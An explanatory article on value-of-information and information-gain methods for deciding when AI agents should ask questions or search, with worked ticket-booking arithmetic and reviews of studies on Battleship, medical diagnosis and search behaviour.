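# Using value-of-information estimates and human feedback to direct an AI system's information seeking

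## How the value of a piece of information is defined

Value of information is a measure from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision maker learns something before deciding. Statisticians and economists developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, largely to work out how much statistical sampling is worth paying for. Researchers now apply this measure to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by searching the web, running code, operating websites or writing to people. Most of these agents are built on large language models.

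Such agents often have to choose between acting and finding out more. In an example from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to book a flight to London but doesn't mention a budget, a departure time or how they feel about layovers. The agent can guess and risk buying the wrong flight, or ask and take up the user's time. Many systems ask a fixed number of questions, or keep asking while the model's confidence is below some threshold. Dong and colleagues object that under either rule the agent doesn't weigh what it would gain from asking against the effort it demands from the user, and that developers have to retune the threshold for each task.

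To estimate the value of information, an agent predicts how much each possible query (a question to a person, a search, a test, or a call to another tool) would improve the outcome, then subtracts the query's cost. It makes the query only if the result is positive. The estimate depends on how relevant the query is to the goal, what the agent already knows, and the cost. People supply many of the answers and can also tell the agent that it is asking too many or too few questions.

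### From a belief to a value

Take an agent that must choose one action, *a*, from a list. How well the action turns out depends on something the agent does not know, such as what the traveller really wants. Call that unknown θ. The agent's belief, *b*, assigns a probability *b*(θ) to each possibility. The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*(θ, *a*), which is a score for taking action *a* when θ is the truth. The expected utility of an action is its average score, with the belief supplying the weights:

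EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An agent that has to act at once does best to take the action with the highest expected utility. The value of acting now is therefore

V(b) = max_a EU(a | b)

Now let the agent put a query *q* first. Each possible answer *y* would turn its present belief (the prior) into a revised one, *b_y* (the posterior). Bayes' rule governs the revision: it raises the probability of those possibilities that made the answer likely and lowers the rest. After answer *y* the agent would choose again, on the new belief, and could expect V(b_y). It cannot know beforehand which answer will come, so it averages over all of them:

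V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference between the two, and the net value takes off the acquisition cost *c*:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

Net value(q) = VoI(q) − c(q)

Dong and colleagues use these formulas. Their agent computes the net value of every candidate question, asks the one with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. The calculation assumes that the agent will act right after this one answer, so it is a one-step, or myopic, estimate.

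The method goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), which deals with decisions where the decision maker can run an experiment first. The book distinguishes terminal analysis, which is choosing an act after seeing the experiment's result, from preposterior analysis, which is evaluating an experiment before running it. In a preposterior analysis, the decision maker finds the best act and its expected utility for each possible result, then averages those utilities over the results. V_post is the outcome of this analysis. A language-model agent does the same analysis when it imagines a user's possible replies before asking a question.

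In their book, Raiffa and Schlaifer attached a utility to the complete combination of experiment, result, act and true state, so in the general case the cost of finding out is not a separate item. Subtracting *c* is a simplification that works when the cost adds up independently of how the decision turns out and is on the same scale as the outcome. They also held that formal analysis begins only after the decision maker has picked, by intuition, a set of acts worth considering. The value of information depends on that set. If a booking program's set leaves out the cheap fare, no answer can lead the program to buy it, so questions about which fare to choose get a value of zero.

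### A worked example

An assistant has to book a traveller either a flexible ticket or a cheap one. The right ticket scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0. The assistant estimates from earlier trips that there is a 0.7 probability the traveller needs the flexible ticket.

Booking the flexible option has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and booking the cheap option has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The value of acting now is the larger of the two, 7.

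Suppose the assistant can ask the traveller, who knows the answer and reports it without error. The reply is "flexible" with probability 0.7 and "cheap" with probability 0.3. The assistant books the option the traveller names and scores 10 in either case, so the expected score after asking is 10. The expected score without asking is 7, so the answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

Now suppose the traveller is on a plane and the assistant can only ask a colleague, who names the right ticket 80% of the time whichever one it is. The colleague says "flexible" either correctly, when flexible is right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or mistakenly, when cheap is right (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), so the assistant hears "flexible" with probability 0.62. Its belief in flexible then rises to 0.56 / 0.62, about 0.90, and the best booking has an expected score of about 9.03. The assistant hears "cheap" with probability 0.38, which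 is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 when cheap is right plus 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 when flexible is right. Its belief in cheap is then 0.24 / 0.38, about 0.63, so it switches to the cheap ticket, with an expected score of about 6.32. The average expected score is 0.62 × 9.03 + 0.38 × 6.32 = 8.0, so the colleague's answer is worth 1.0.

If the colleague is right only 70% of the time, asking no longer raises the expected score. The reply "flexible" has probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and raises the assistant's belief in flexible to about 0.84. The reply "cheap" has probability 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 and lowers that belief to 0.5, where flexible is still as good a choice as any. The expected score after asking is 0.58 × 8.45 + 0.42 × 5 = 7.0, the same as without asking. Neither reply makes a different booking better, so the value of asking is 0, even though either reply would change the assistant's belief and the expected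 information gain (the expected drop in uncertainty, in bits) is positive.

A quicker way to get the same numbers also shows more clearly where the value comes from. An answer helps when it changes a wrong booking to a right one, and hurts when it does the reverse. The 80% colleague's answer corrects the booking in 24% of cases, where cheap is right and the colleague says so, and makes it wrong in 14%, where flexible is right and the colleague says cheap. The difference is 10% of cases at 10 points each, so the answer is worth 1.0 point on average. For the 70% colleague, both figures are 21%, so the value is zero.

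Decision analysts call the traveller's error-free reply perfect information and the colleague's opinion imperfect information. The classic treatment of perfect information is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, which calculates the most that a construction company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. Perfect information is rarely available, but its value is an upper limit on the value of imperfect information about the same question. No query about which ticket is right can therefore be worth more than 3. If the cheapest way of finding out costs 4, the assistant can book at once without estimating how reliable anyone's answer would be.

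Papers use the term "value of information" differently. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole expected value after the answer, written V_post above. The paper by Dong and colleagues separates value from net value in its equations, but uses "VoI" for the net value in its algorithm listing. If asking the traveller costs 0.5, the question's "value of information" is therefore 10, 3 or 2.5, depending on the convention. The agent makes the same choice under all three, since asking is worthwhile exactly when V_post minus the cost exceeds V(b). But figures from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly, so from here on the term always means the difference between V_post and V(b), which is 3 in this case.

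### Where the three ingredients enter

The utilities capture how much a piece of information matters to the goal. Suppose the airline will exchange a wrong ticket for a fee worth 1 point, so that the wrong ticket now scores 9. Booking flexible at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, and a perfect answer from the traveller adds only 0.3. The assistant is exactly as uncertain as before, but the question has lost nine tenths of its value because a mistake now loses only 1 point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that counts the value of corrections users could make after it acts. When users can correct it, it often calculates that asking first adds nothing. They point out that most earlier work on clarifying questions assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant commits to an answer.

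The assistant's prior knowledge affects the value of information through its belief. With scores of 10 and 0, a perfect answer is worth 10 times the probability that the current choice is wrong. An assistant that is 95% sure of "flexible" would gain 0.5 on average from asking the traveller, while one that thinks both options equally likely would gain 5. The assistant also uses its belief to calculate how likely each reply is, so if it has a poor picture of the traveller, it will misjudge both how likely it is to be wrong and what it is likely to hear.

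Finally, the agent subtracts the acquisition cost. At a cost of 0.5, the traveller's answer has a net value of 2.5, the 80% colleague's 0.5 and the 70% colleague's −0.5. At a cost of 2, only the traveller is still worth asking. The formula has a single cost term, and the agent ignores any cost the designer leaves out of it.

Dong and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into query ambiguity, task risk and cognitive load, which correspond roughly to the belief, the utilities and the cost. Belief and utilities are combined inside the maximum rather than simply added, so a very uncertain agent may have nothing worth asking, while a fairly confident one may have good reason to check when the stakes are high.

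### Free information has no negative expected value

In the ticket example, the value of an answer fell to zero as the colleague grew less reliable, but it never became negative. In general, information that takes no resources to get never has a negative expected value for an agent that updates its belief correctly.

The proof is short. Let *a\** be the action the agent would take now. After any answer *y* the agent could still take *a\**, so the best it can do then is at least as good:

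V(b_y) ≥ EU(a\* | b_y)

We average both sides over the possible answers, weighting each answer by its probability. The left side becomes V_post. If beliefs are updated correctly, the posteriors average to the prior under these weights. Because expected utility is linear in the belief, the right side becomes EU(a\* | b), which is V(b). Hence V_post − V(b) is never negative.

Plotting each ticket's expected score against the probability that flexible is right gives the same result and shows when the gain is above zero. One ticket's line rises from 0 to 10 and the other's falls from 10 to 0. The value of acting, V, follows whichever line is higher, so its graph is V-shaped, with its lowest point at a probability of one half. The maximum of linear functions is always convex, meaning that it never bulges upwards. Asking a colleague splits the current belief into two possible beliefs, one for each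 answer. For the 80% colleague, 0.70 splits into about 0.90 and 0.37, which lie on different arms of the V, so their average height is greater than the height of the curve at 0.70. For the 70% colleague, it splits into 0.84 and 0.50, which lie on the same straight arm, so their average height equals the height at 0.70 and there is no gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove the result for their assistant in this form, using Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

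The standard reference is a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability is simply a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. Good replied that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. His algebra reduces to the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country. Similarly, an agent that asks a question before acting can pick a separate action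 for each possible answer.

Several people found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved a version in a note that was first published in 1990 (*Weight or the Value of Knowledge*). Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson. L. J. Savage included a proof in his *Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

The gain is strictly positive unless some single action is a best choice after every possible answer. Torsell's statement is slightly stronger: the gain is strictly positive unless the set of best actions is identical for every answer. The example of the 70% colleague shows that this is slightly too strong. The reply "cheap" makes the two tickets equally good, so the set of best actions changes, but the value is still zero because the flexible ticket is in the set after every reply.

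The guarantee also holds only on average, as the agent judges it before asking. Ahmed and Salow stress that a tip may mislead. The colleague who is right 80% of the time still turns a good booking into a bad one about one time in seven, even though their free opinion is well worth having.

### The conditions behind the result

Good's theorem is easy to overextend because it covers only information that is "free" in a strict sense. In Ahmed and Salow's statement, free information has no cost that the agent recognises, including time and missed opportunities. The observation must also not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. The theorem therefore applies to an agent's question only if asking it doesn't change what the agent can do or how well each option would turn out, though it may change what the agent believes.

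That condition can easily fail. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz borrows the case of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free and relevant, but a reader who likes suspense is right to refuse it because it would ruin the novel. For the booking assistant, the condition can fail because of delay. If the flexible seats sell out while it waits for the traveller's reply, only the cheap ticket remains, and even a perfect answer leaves it with an expected score of 3 instead of the 7 it could have had. Counting that loss of 4 as part of the acquisition cost preserves the theorem and is tidier, but it only helps an agent that anticipates the loss.

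Correct updating is a demanding condition too. The agent calculates the expected gain from its own probabilities, and the theorem does not guarantee a real gain when these are wrong. If an assistant believes a colleague is 90% reliable when the true figure is 60%, it calculates the value of asking as 10 × 0.9 − 7 = 2. Given its beliefs, it is rational to ask and follow whatever the colleague says, but its real expected score is then 6, one point lower than if it had never asked.

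The agent must also be able to use the answer when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that an agent gains nothing from asking if its action does not respond to its new belief. They also consider an agent that works more like a language model, drafting a few candidate actions and picking one instead of searching every possible action for the best. The draft it picks after getting the answer may be poor. Suppose scores span a range *D*, and each of *K* drafts comes within ε of the best possible action with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected shortfall is then at most ε + (D − ε)δ^K. If the range is 10 points, the tolerance ε is 0.5 and each draft has a 50% chance of being good enough, this bound is about 1.7 with three drafts and 0.8 with five. An answer worth 1.0 to an agent that always chooses the best action is therefore guaranteed to help on average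 with five drafts. With three it may still help, but the bound does not guarantee it.

The proofs also assume that the possible answers are mutually exclusive and that exactly one of them comes back. Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which the answers overlap. A viewer glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, the viewer learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three numbers are even. So a glance always makes the wrong parity look likelier. Suppose the viewer is offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Someone who does not look will sensibly decline both, but someone who looks will buy the losing one every time.

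The case depends on a contested account of what a glance teaches, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. One objection is that a real viewer would put most of the probability on the middle position and would then bet correctly. Still, the assumption the case brings out is substantive. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation feasible. A closed list also keeps the replies distinct, so the agent can tell which one it received. With free-form replies, the agent may be less sure what it has learned. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) offers some reassurance by extending Good's result to a decision maker who is unsure what the evidence was and revises its probabilities by a rule designed for that situation.

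### Two kinds of human feedback

People know much of the information that an assistant lacks, so many of its queries go to them. The traveller's reply, "flexible", is the *y* in the formulas. It changes the assistant's belief about which ticket is right, and the assistant then chooses again. Feedback that the agent requested as information, such as this reply or a choice between two sample itineraries, is a human answer.

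People can also judge the information seeking itself. "You didn't need to ask me that" is feedback on the assistant's estimates, not on which ticket to book. Perhaps the question was more of a burden to the traveller than the assistant assumed, or perhaps the traveller's calendar already made the answer plain and the assistant should have been more confident. This human assessment can change the figures in the next calculation, or serve as a training signal for an agent that learns when to ask.

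One message may contain both an answer and feedback about the question, as in "flexible, obviously, and stop asking". An agent that treats the whole message as an answer will book the right ticket but keep asking needless questions.

Assessments need a different kind of care because people usually give them after they know the outcome. In the example of the colleague who is right 80% of the time, asking at a cost of 0.5 has a net value of 0.5, so the assistant is right to ask. But with probability 0.62 the colleague says "flexible" and the assistant books the ticket it would have booked anyway. In hindsight, the question changed nothing and took up someone's time. A person who judges each question by whether the reply made a difference would therefore mark down a sound decision more often than not.

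## Goal relevance, and why reducing uncertainty is not enough

In the ticket example, the opinion of the colleague who is right 70% of the time changes what the assistant believes but never improves the booking. Many systems for choosing questions would still give that opinion a positive score, because they measure only how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. This measure, expected information gain, is often a reasonable stand-in for the value of information, but it fails when the uncertainty has no bearing on what the agent should do.

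### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a belief *b*, it is

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain, 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, interpret it as the number of bits it takes, on average, to identify the unknown. The expected information gain of a query is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

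EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q, b) · H(b_y)

The formula has the same form as the one for the value of information, but H depends only on the belief, while V also depends on the utilities. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in his 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

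The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the traveller needing the flexible ticket, so its belief has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the colleague who is right 70% of the time says "flexible", the entropy falls to 0.62 bits. If the colleague says "cheap", the two tickets become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. These answers have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42, so the expected entropy after asking is 0.78 bits and the expected information gain is 0.10 bits.

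Now suppose the assistant could ask whether the traveller prefers tea or coffee. It considers both equally likely, and the answer would give it no information about tickets.

| Answer | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller names the right ticket | 0.88 | 3 |
| Opinion of the 80% colleague | 0.24 | 1 |
| Opinion of the 70% colleague | 0.10 | 0 |
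| Traveller names a favourite drink | 1.00 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised information gain over everything it didn't know about the traveller would ask about drinks first. If it counted only information about the ticket, the drink question would score zero, but the 70% colleague's opinion would still score above zero even though it is too weak to change the booking. Bits also don't measure the stakes. When the airline will exchange a wrong ticket for 1 point, the traveller's answer still carries 0.88 bits, but its value drops from 3 points to 0.3. Ronald Howard made the same complaint in 1966. In a remark that Lu and colleagues quote, he said that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either gives you the same amount of information.

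An answer's expected information gain does limit its value. If scores span a range *D*, an answer with an expected gain of *I* bits can be worth at most about D · √(0.35 · I). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be when the information separating them is small. For the 70% colleague, the limit is 1.9 points. If asking lowers the score by 2 points, the agent can reject the question without further calculation. If asking lowers it by only 0.5, the question may still be worthwhile, and the agent has to work out whether any reply would change its action.

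### Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. When rewards are rare, the agent may act for a long time without any sign that it is doing well, so designers sometimes add a curiosity reward. A common version rewards the agent for observations that its model predicted badly, on the theory that bad predictions indicate places it hasn't explored.

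That theory fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it. The standard demonstration is in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a 2019 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. They put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random image. Each new image surprised the agent and so earned it a reward. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning of the maze, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after enough training. Lu and colleagues cite the study as a warning that irrelevant but complex patterns can hold a curious agent's attention and keep it from useful information.

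The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty explains the failure. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how it works. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, every toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the agent keeps earning a reward for surprise without learning anything. If the coin instead has either a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads, with both equally likely, the first toss is just as unpredictable, but it provides 0.53 bits of information about which kind of coin it is. Later tosses provide less and less as the agent finds out.

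Later curiosity measures try to reward only uncertainty that the agent can reduce by learning. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train several predictive models on the same experience and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. When the agent watches a television showing random noise, the models all learn to predict the same average picture, so their disagreement fades and the reward shrinks. Developers have since also used information gain to train language-model agents, rewarding them for useful queries.

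This keeps the agent away from the noise but doesn't direct its curiosity toward its goal. The agent could keep learning from a television that showed an endless supply of real documentaries, but that wouldn't help it get through the maze. Lu and colleagues call the general problem the curse of curiosity. Identifying a complex environment completely takes an enormous or even infinite number of bits, so an agent that gathers them indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime on irrelevant ones.

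Their remedy is for the designer to pick a learning target, χ, which is a limited piece of knowledge that the agent should pursue in place of the whole environment ℰ. A good target takes few bits to learn and still supports a good policy. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's regret, meaning its total expected shortfall compared with the best possible behaviour:

Regret(agent) ≤ √( I(χ; ℰ) · Σ_t Γ_t ) + Regret(target policy)

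Here I(χ; ℰ) is the number of bits about the environment that the target contains. Γ_t, the information ratio at step *t*, is the square of what the agent sacrifices at that step, relative to the policy it would follow if it knew the target, divided by the information it gains about the target. A smaller target shrinks the first term, and cutting the bits to a quarter halves it if the ratios stay the same. But leaving something important out of the target increases the second term, so the choice of target depends on the utilities. For the booking assistant, "which ticket is right" is a good target. Learning "everything about the traveller" would take far more bits without improving the booking.

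### What better questions did for play in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) tests how much information gain helps when the agent also has to act. In its version of the board game Battleship, a Captain looks for four ships hidden on an 8×8 grid. The Captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes/no questions, which are answered by a Spotter who sees the whole board.

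Their method for choosing questions starts with a language model that proposes up to ten candidates. A model turns each candidate into a short Python program, and the system runs that program on a sample of boards consistent with the game so far. If a weighted share *p* of those boards gives the answer "yes", and the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time, then

EIG = H₂(0.1 + 0.8p) − H₂(0.1)

where H₂(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability *x*. The gain is largest when half the boards say yes. Its maximum is then 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as for the first toss of the 90/10 coin. The system asks the best candidate. It then multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the reply by 0.9 and that of every other board by 0.1, and rescales.

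The researchers could turn this method on or off independently of a second one, which fires at the square most likely to contain a ship according to the sampled boards. They ran 54 games for each combination and scored play with F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Llama-4-Scout: bits per question | F1 | GPT-4o: bits per question | F1 | GPT-5: bits per question | F1 |
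|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.242 | 0.367 | 0.296 | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| Better questions | 0.469 | 0.393 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.698 |
| Better shots | 0.266 | 0.685 | 0.348 | 0.727 | 0.474 | 0.708 |
| Both | 0.479 | 0.741 | 0.501 | 0.753 | 0.499 | 0.722 |

The paper's headline claim seems to combine figures from two different models. The claim is that question selection raised the gain by up to 0.227 bits, "94.2% of the achievable noise ceiling". Llama-4-Scout's gain rose by 0.227 bits, to 88% of the ceiling. GPT-5's gain reached about 94% of the ceiling, but it rose by only 0.03, from 0.470.

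Almost doubling the information in each of Llama-4-Scout's questions raised its F1 by 0.026, while choosing better shots with its own mediocre questions raised it by 0.318. A baseline that asked no questions and fired at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, level with the human players' 0.615 and far above Llama-4-Scout with near-optimal questions. Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't turn what they had learned into accurate shots. This fits the earlier result that an agent gains nothing from an answer if its action doesn't respond to its new belief. Neither the method for better questions nor the one for better shots helped GPT-5 significantly, since it was already asking good questions and using the answers.

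Good questions raised F1 more when they informed the choice of shots, at least for Llama-4-Scout, where the gain was 0.056 instead of 0.026. For GPT-4o, the difference was negligible (0.026 against 0.021).

Grand and colleagues also added a rule for when to ask. The Captain asks only if the expected hit probability after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the hit probability of the best shot now. This is a one-step estimate of the value of information, with hit probability as the utility and the discount in place of a penalty for asking. The rule brought F1 to 0.764 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.782 for GPT-4o. It also spread their questions over the game, whereas Llama-4-Scout alone had tended to use them all at the start. With all three methods, both models beat GPT-5 in about two thirds of matched games.

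The system uses the rule only to decide whether to ask a question. It still chooses which question by information gain, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing questions by their effect on the next shot would have worked better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made that kind of comparison with REVOIR.

### Scoring information about a diagnosis against its cost

CuriosiTree, the system that Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, describe, deals with relevance by fixing the target in advance. A language model plays a clinician who starts out knowing nothing about a patient and has to name the disease. It can reason to itself or search Wikipedia at a cost of 1, ask the patient a question at a cost of 2, or order a laboratory test at a cost of 3. At each turn the model drafts five actions of each type, and the system takes the one with the highest score:

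score = EIG about the diagnosis − λ · cost, with λ = 0.1

To estimate the gain, the system lists the most likely diagnoses, simulates what the patient or laboratory would report under each one, and asks the model which diagnoses are consistent with that report. It must simulate a report for each diagnosis separately because a language model otherwise produces reports that are too similar. Instead of calculating entropy, the system uses a cruder measure, −log of the share of listed diagnoses that remain consistent with the report.

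As a check, Cooper and colleagues scored four questions and found that the ranking largely matched intuition. "What brings you into the clinic today?" scored well, and a question about the best brand of barbecue scored badly, as it should when only information about the diagnosis counts. They also simulated ten diseases, with fifty runs per method for each disease. For lupus, the disease they highlight, CuriosiTree reached the right diagnosis more often and at lower cost than random choice or a model that rated the actions itself. Systems that could only reason or only search Wikipedia never diagnosed lupus correctly.

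This is evidence that an explicit score can beat a model's unaided judgement, but the setting is artificial. A language model played the patients, and Cooper and colleagues call the cost figures largely arbitrary. The score also has gaps. It gives as much credit for ruling out a diagnosis with a probability of 1% as for ruling out one with a probability of 40%. It gives equal credit for distinguishing two diseases that call for the same treatment and two that call for opposite treatments. It gives no credit for information about a disease that isn't on the list. In one printed run, for a patient with hypertension, the system looked up heat-related illness, ordered a urinalysis, asked about the food at a family reunion, and used up its budget without checking the patient's blood pressure.

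CuriosiTree stops when its confidence in one diagnosis passes a threshold or the budget runs out, not when further information would cost more than it is worth. It therefore still relies on the kind of threshold that Dong and colleagues object to. The value λ = 0.1 only sets an exchange rate between information and cost. A designer who wanted that rate to reflect the harm a wrong diagnosis does to a patient would need utilities.

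### The case for information gain

The lack of utilities is also the main attraction of information gain, which can be computed from the belief alone. It is hard to write down how bad every possible mistake would be, and a designer who gets those numbers wrong will get wrong values even from a correct formula.

Choosing questions by information gain also suits tasks where the goal is to identify something. Grand and colleagues repeated their experiment with the game Guess Who?, in which the player has eight yes/no questions to find one character among 100, and then a single guess. Choosing questions this way added only about 0.06 bits per question, much less than in Battleship, but the success rate rose from 30% to 45% for Llama-4-Scout and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o. With 60 games per condition, differences of this size could partly be chance, but an improvement makes sense because all the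 information is about the character the player has to name.

Games like this also show a weakness in one-step estimates of value. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and the agent may open just one. Asking "is it in the first four?" yields 1 bit of information, and asking "is it in box 1?" yields 0.54 bits. If the agent has to choose a box right after the answer, both questions are equally valuable, because each raises its chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4. But with three questions, halving the boxes each time finds the prize for certain, while asking about one box at a time succeeds only half the time. A one-step estimate rates the two first questions equally, whereas information gain favors halving because it counts progress that becomes useful only after later questions.

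The same reasoning applies to decisions that nobody has specified yet. A scientist mapping a new protein, or an assistant getting to know a new user, can't list everything the knowledge will be good for. *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2012) found that people seem to favour information gain even when a task has clear point penalties. Sixteen students uncovered squares on a grid to locate a hidden letter shape, losing 1 point for each square and 2 points for each error when they later filled in the rest of the shape. The researchers ranked each choice by its information gain and by its expected savings in points. About 57% of choices were among the top five by information gain, against 35% by expected savings, and information gain fitted every student's choices better.

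The two rankings can differ because the shapes differ in size. If three rectangles are possible, a miss that rules out the smallest eliminates as many possibilities as a miss that rules out the largest, but ruling out the largest leaves fewer squares in doubt and so prevents more errors. In an earlier experiment with nested rectangles, the rankings were almost the same. Markant and Gureckis suggest that people may use information gain as a general-purpose strategy, since it often agrees with expected savings and works even when the consequences of remaining uncertain are hard to predict. That people use it doesn't make it the best strategy for the task, and they may use it because expected savings are too hard to work out mentally.

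### How a more accurate model can serve a goal worse

The essay *More accurate models can be worse* argues that information content is a poor guide even to what an agent should know in general. It considers agents with two parts, a model that learns to predict the world and an actor that uses the model to pursue a goal. In one example, a hungry tourist has a map of restaurants and sights, and a villain swaps it for a book listing who lives in every house in the city. The book contains far more information, and a system that learned from it might well predict facts about the city better, but it doesn't help the tourist find a restaurant.

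In the essay's second story, having more information is worse for nearly every goal. The tourist is now locked in a room with a deadly trap and trades the city book for a whole library about how the trap works. The city book contained the password for the door, and almost any goal requires getting out alive. The story is a response to the objection that more information is still better on average because the book would be better for other goals.

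This is consistent with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, because the tourist gives up a little useful information to get a lot of useless information. He would have no reason to do so if he could keep both. The argument therefore applies to agents that can't keep everything, and Lu and colleagues point out that this includes any agent with bounded memory in a complex environment. If the booking assistant can store only one fact about the traveller and chooses the one with more bits, it will store the favourite drink (1 bit) rather than the right ticket (0.88 bits), and its booking will have an expected score of 7 instead of 10.

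A commenter on the essay describes a case where more information does harm. Database software uses statistics about the stored data to choose the fastest way to run a search, and more detailed statistics occasionally lead it to choose a slower one. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, whereas such software relies on rough estimates.

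Another commenter objects that "accuracy" means nothing until someone specifies which questions the model has to answer, and that the natural choice is the questions the actor will ask. By that standard, the residents' book was never the more accurate one. This seems right, but the difficulty is then predicting what the actor will ask. The essay's author replies that in practice developers measure accuracy on whatever data they have, but concedes that this may often be good enough.

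### Judging relevance when the goal is uncertain

An agent that isn't sure of its goal can treat the goal as one more unknown. The θ in the formulas then covers both the state of the world and what the person wants, and the definition of value of information stays the same. Relevance becomes a matter of degree, because a question may concern something the person only might want. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the traveller will also want the assistant to order a drink, and that the right drink is worth 1 point. Without asking, the assistant would order the wrong one half the time. Asking about the drink is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 points, so it is justified only if the interruption takes less than 0.1 points off the score.

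One-step estimates are especially unreliable here, because facts about the goal and facts about the world may be useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two flights, one cheaper and the other faster. It doesn't know which is which, or whether the traveller cares about price or speed, and all the possibilities are equally likely. The right flight scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Looking up only the fares or asking only about the traveller's priorities leaves the expected score at 5, but doing both raises it to 10. An assistant that values one query at a time gives each a value of zero and books at random. To avoid this, it has to evaluate the two queries together or use information gain over the goal and the fares jointly, which gives each query a value of one bit.

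Averaging over possible goals also requires a common scale. If the designer scores one possible goal from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1,000, questions that matter only to the second will usually rank higher, even when that goal is unlikely. The goals' probabilities don't determine how much a point under one goal is worth under the other, so the designer has to choose this or learn it from the person the agent works for.

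## Prior knowledge and the agent's estimate of what it does not know

An answer is worth most to an agent that would probably act wrongly without it. If an assistant thinks the two tickets are equally likely to be right, the opinion of the colleague who names the right ticket 80% of the time is worth 3 points, because following it raises the expected score from 5 to 8. If the assistant gives the flexible ticket a probability of 0.7, the opinion is worth 1 point. At 0.95, it is worth nothing, because the assistant would still give the flexible ticket a probability of 0.83 after hearing "cheap" and would book the same ticket.

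The same goes for facts that a language model may have learned in training. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, contrast a question about which treaty governs the conventional arms trade with one about which precious metal became cheaper in New Delhi on a particular day in November 2025. A model that learned the treaty in training gains nothing from a web search, but a model trained before that November can only guess at the metal without one. The researchers gave five commercial models 200 general questions like the first and 200 news questions like the second, along with a search tool. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Part of this difference came from wording, as 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On a scale from −1 to 1 for acting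 on gaps in their knowledge, the two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 without one.

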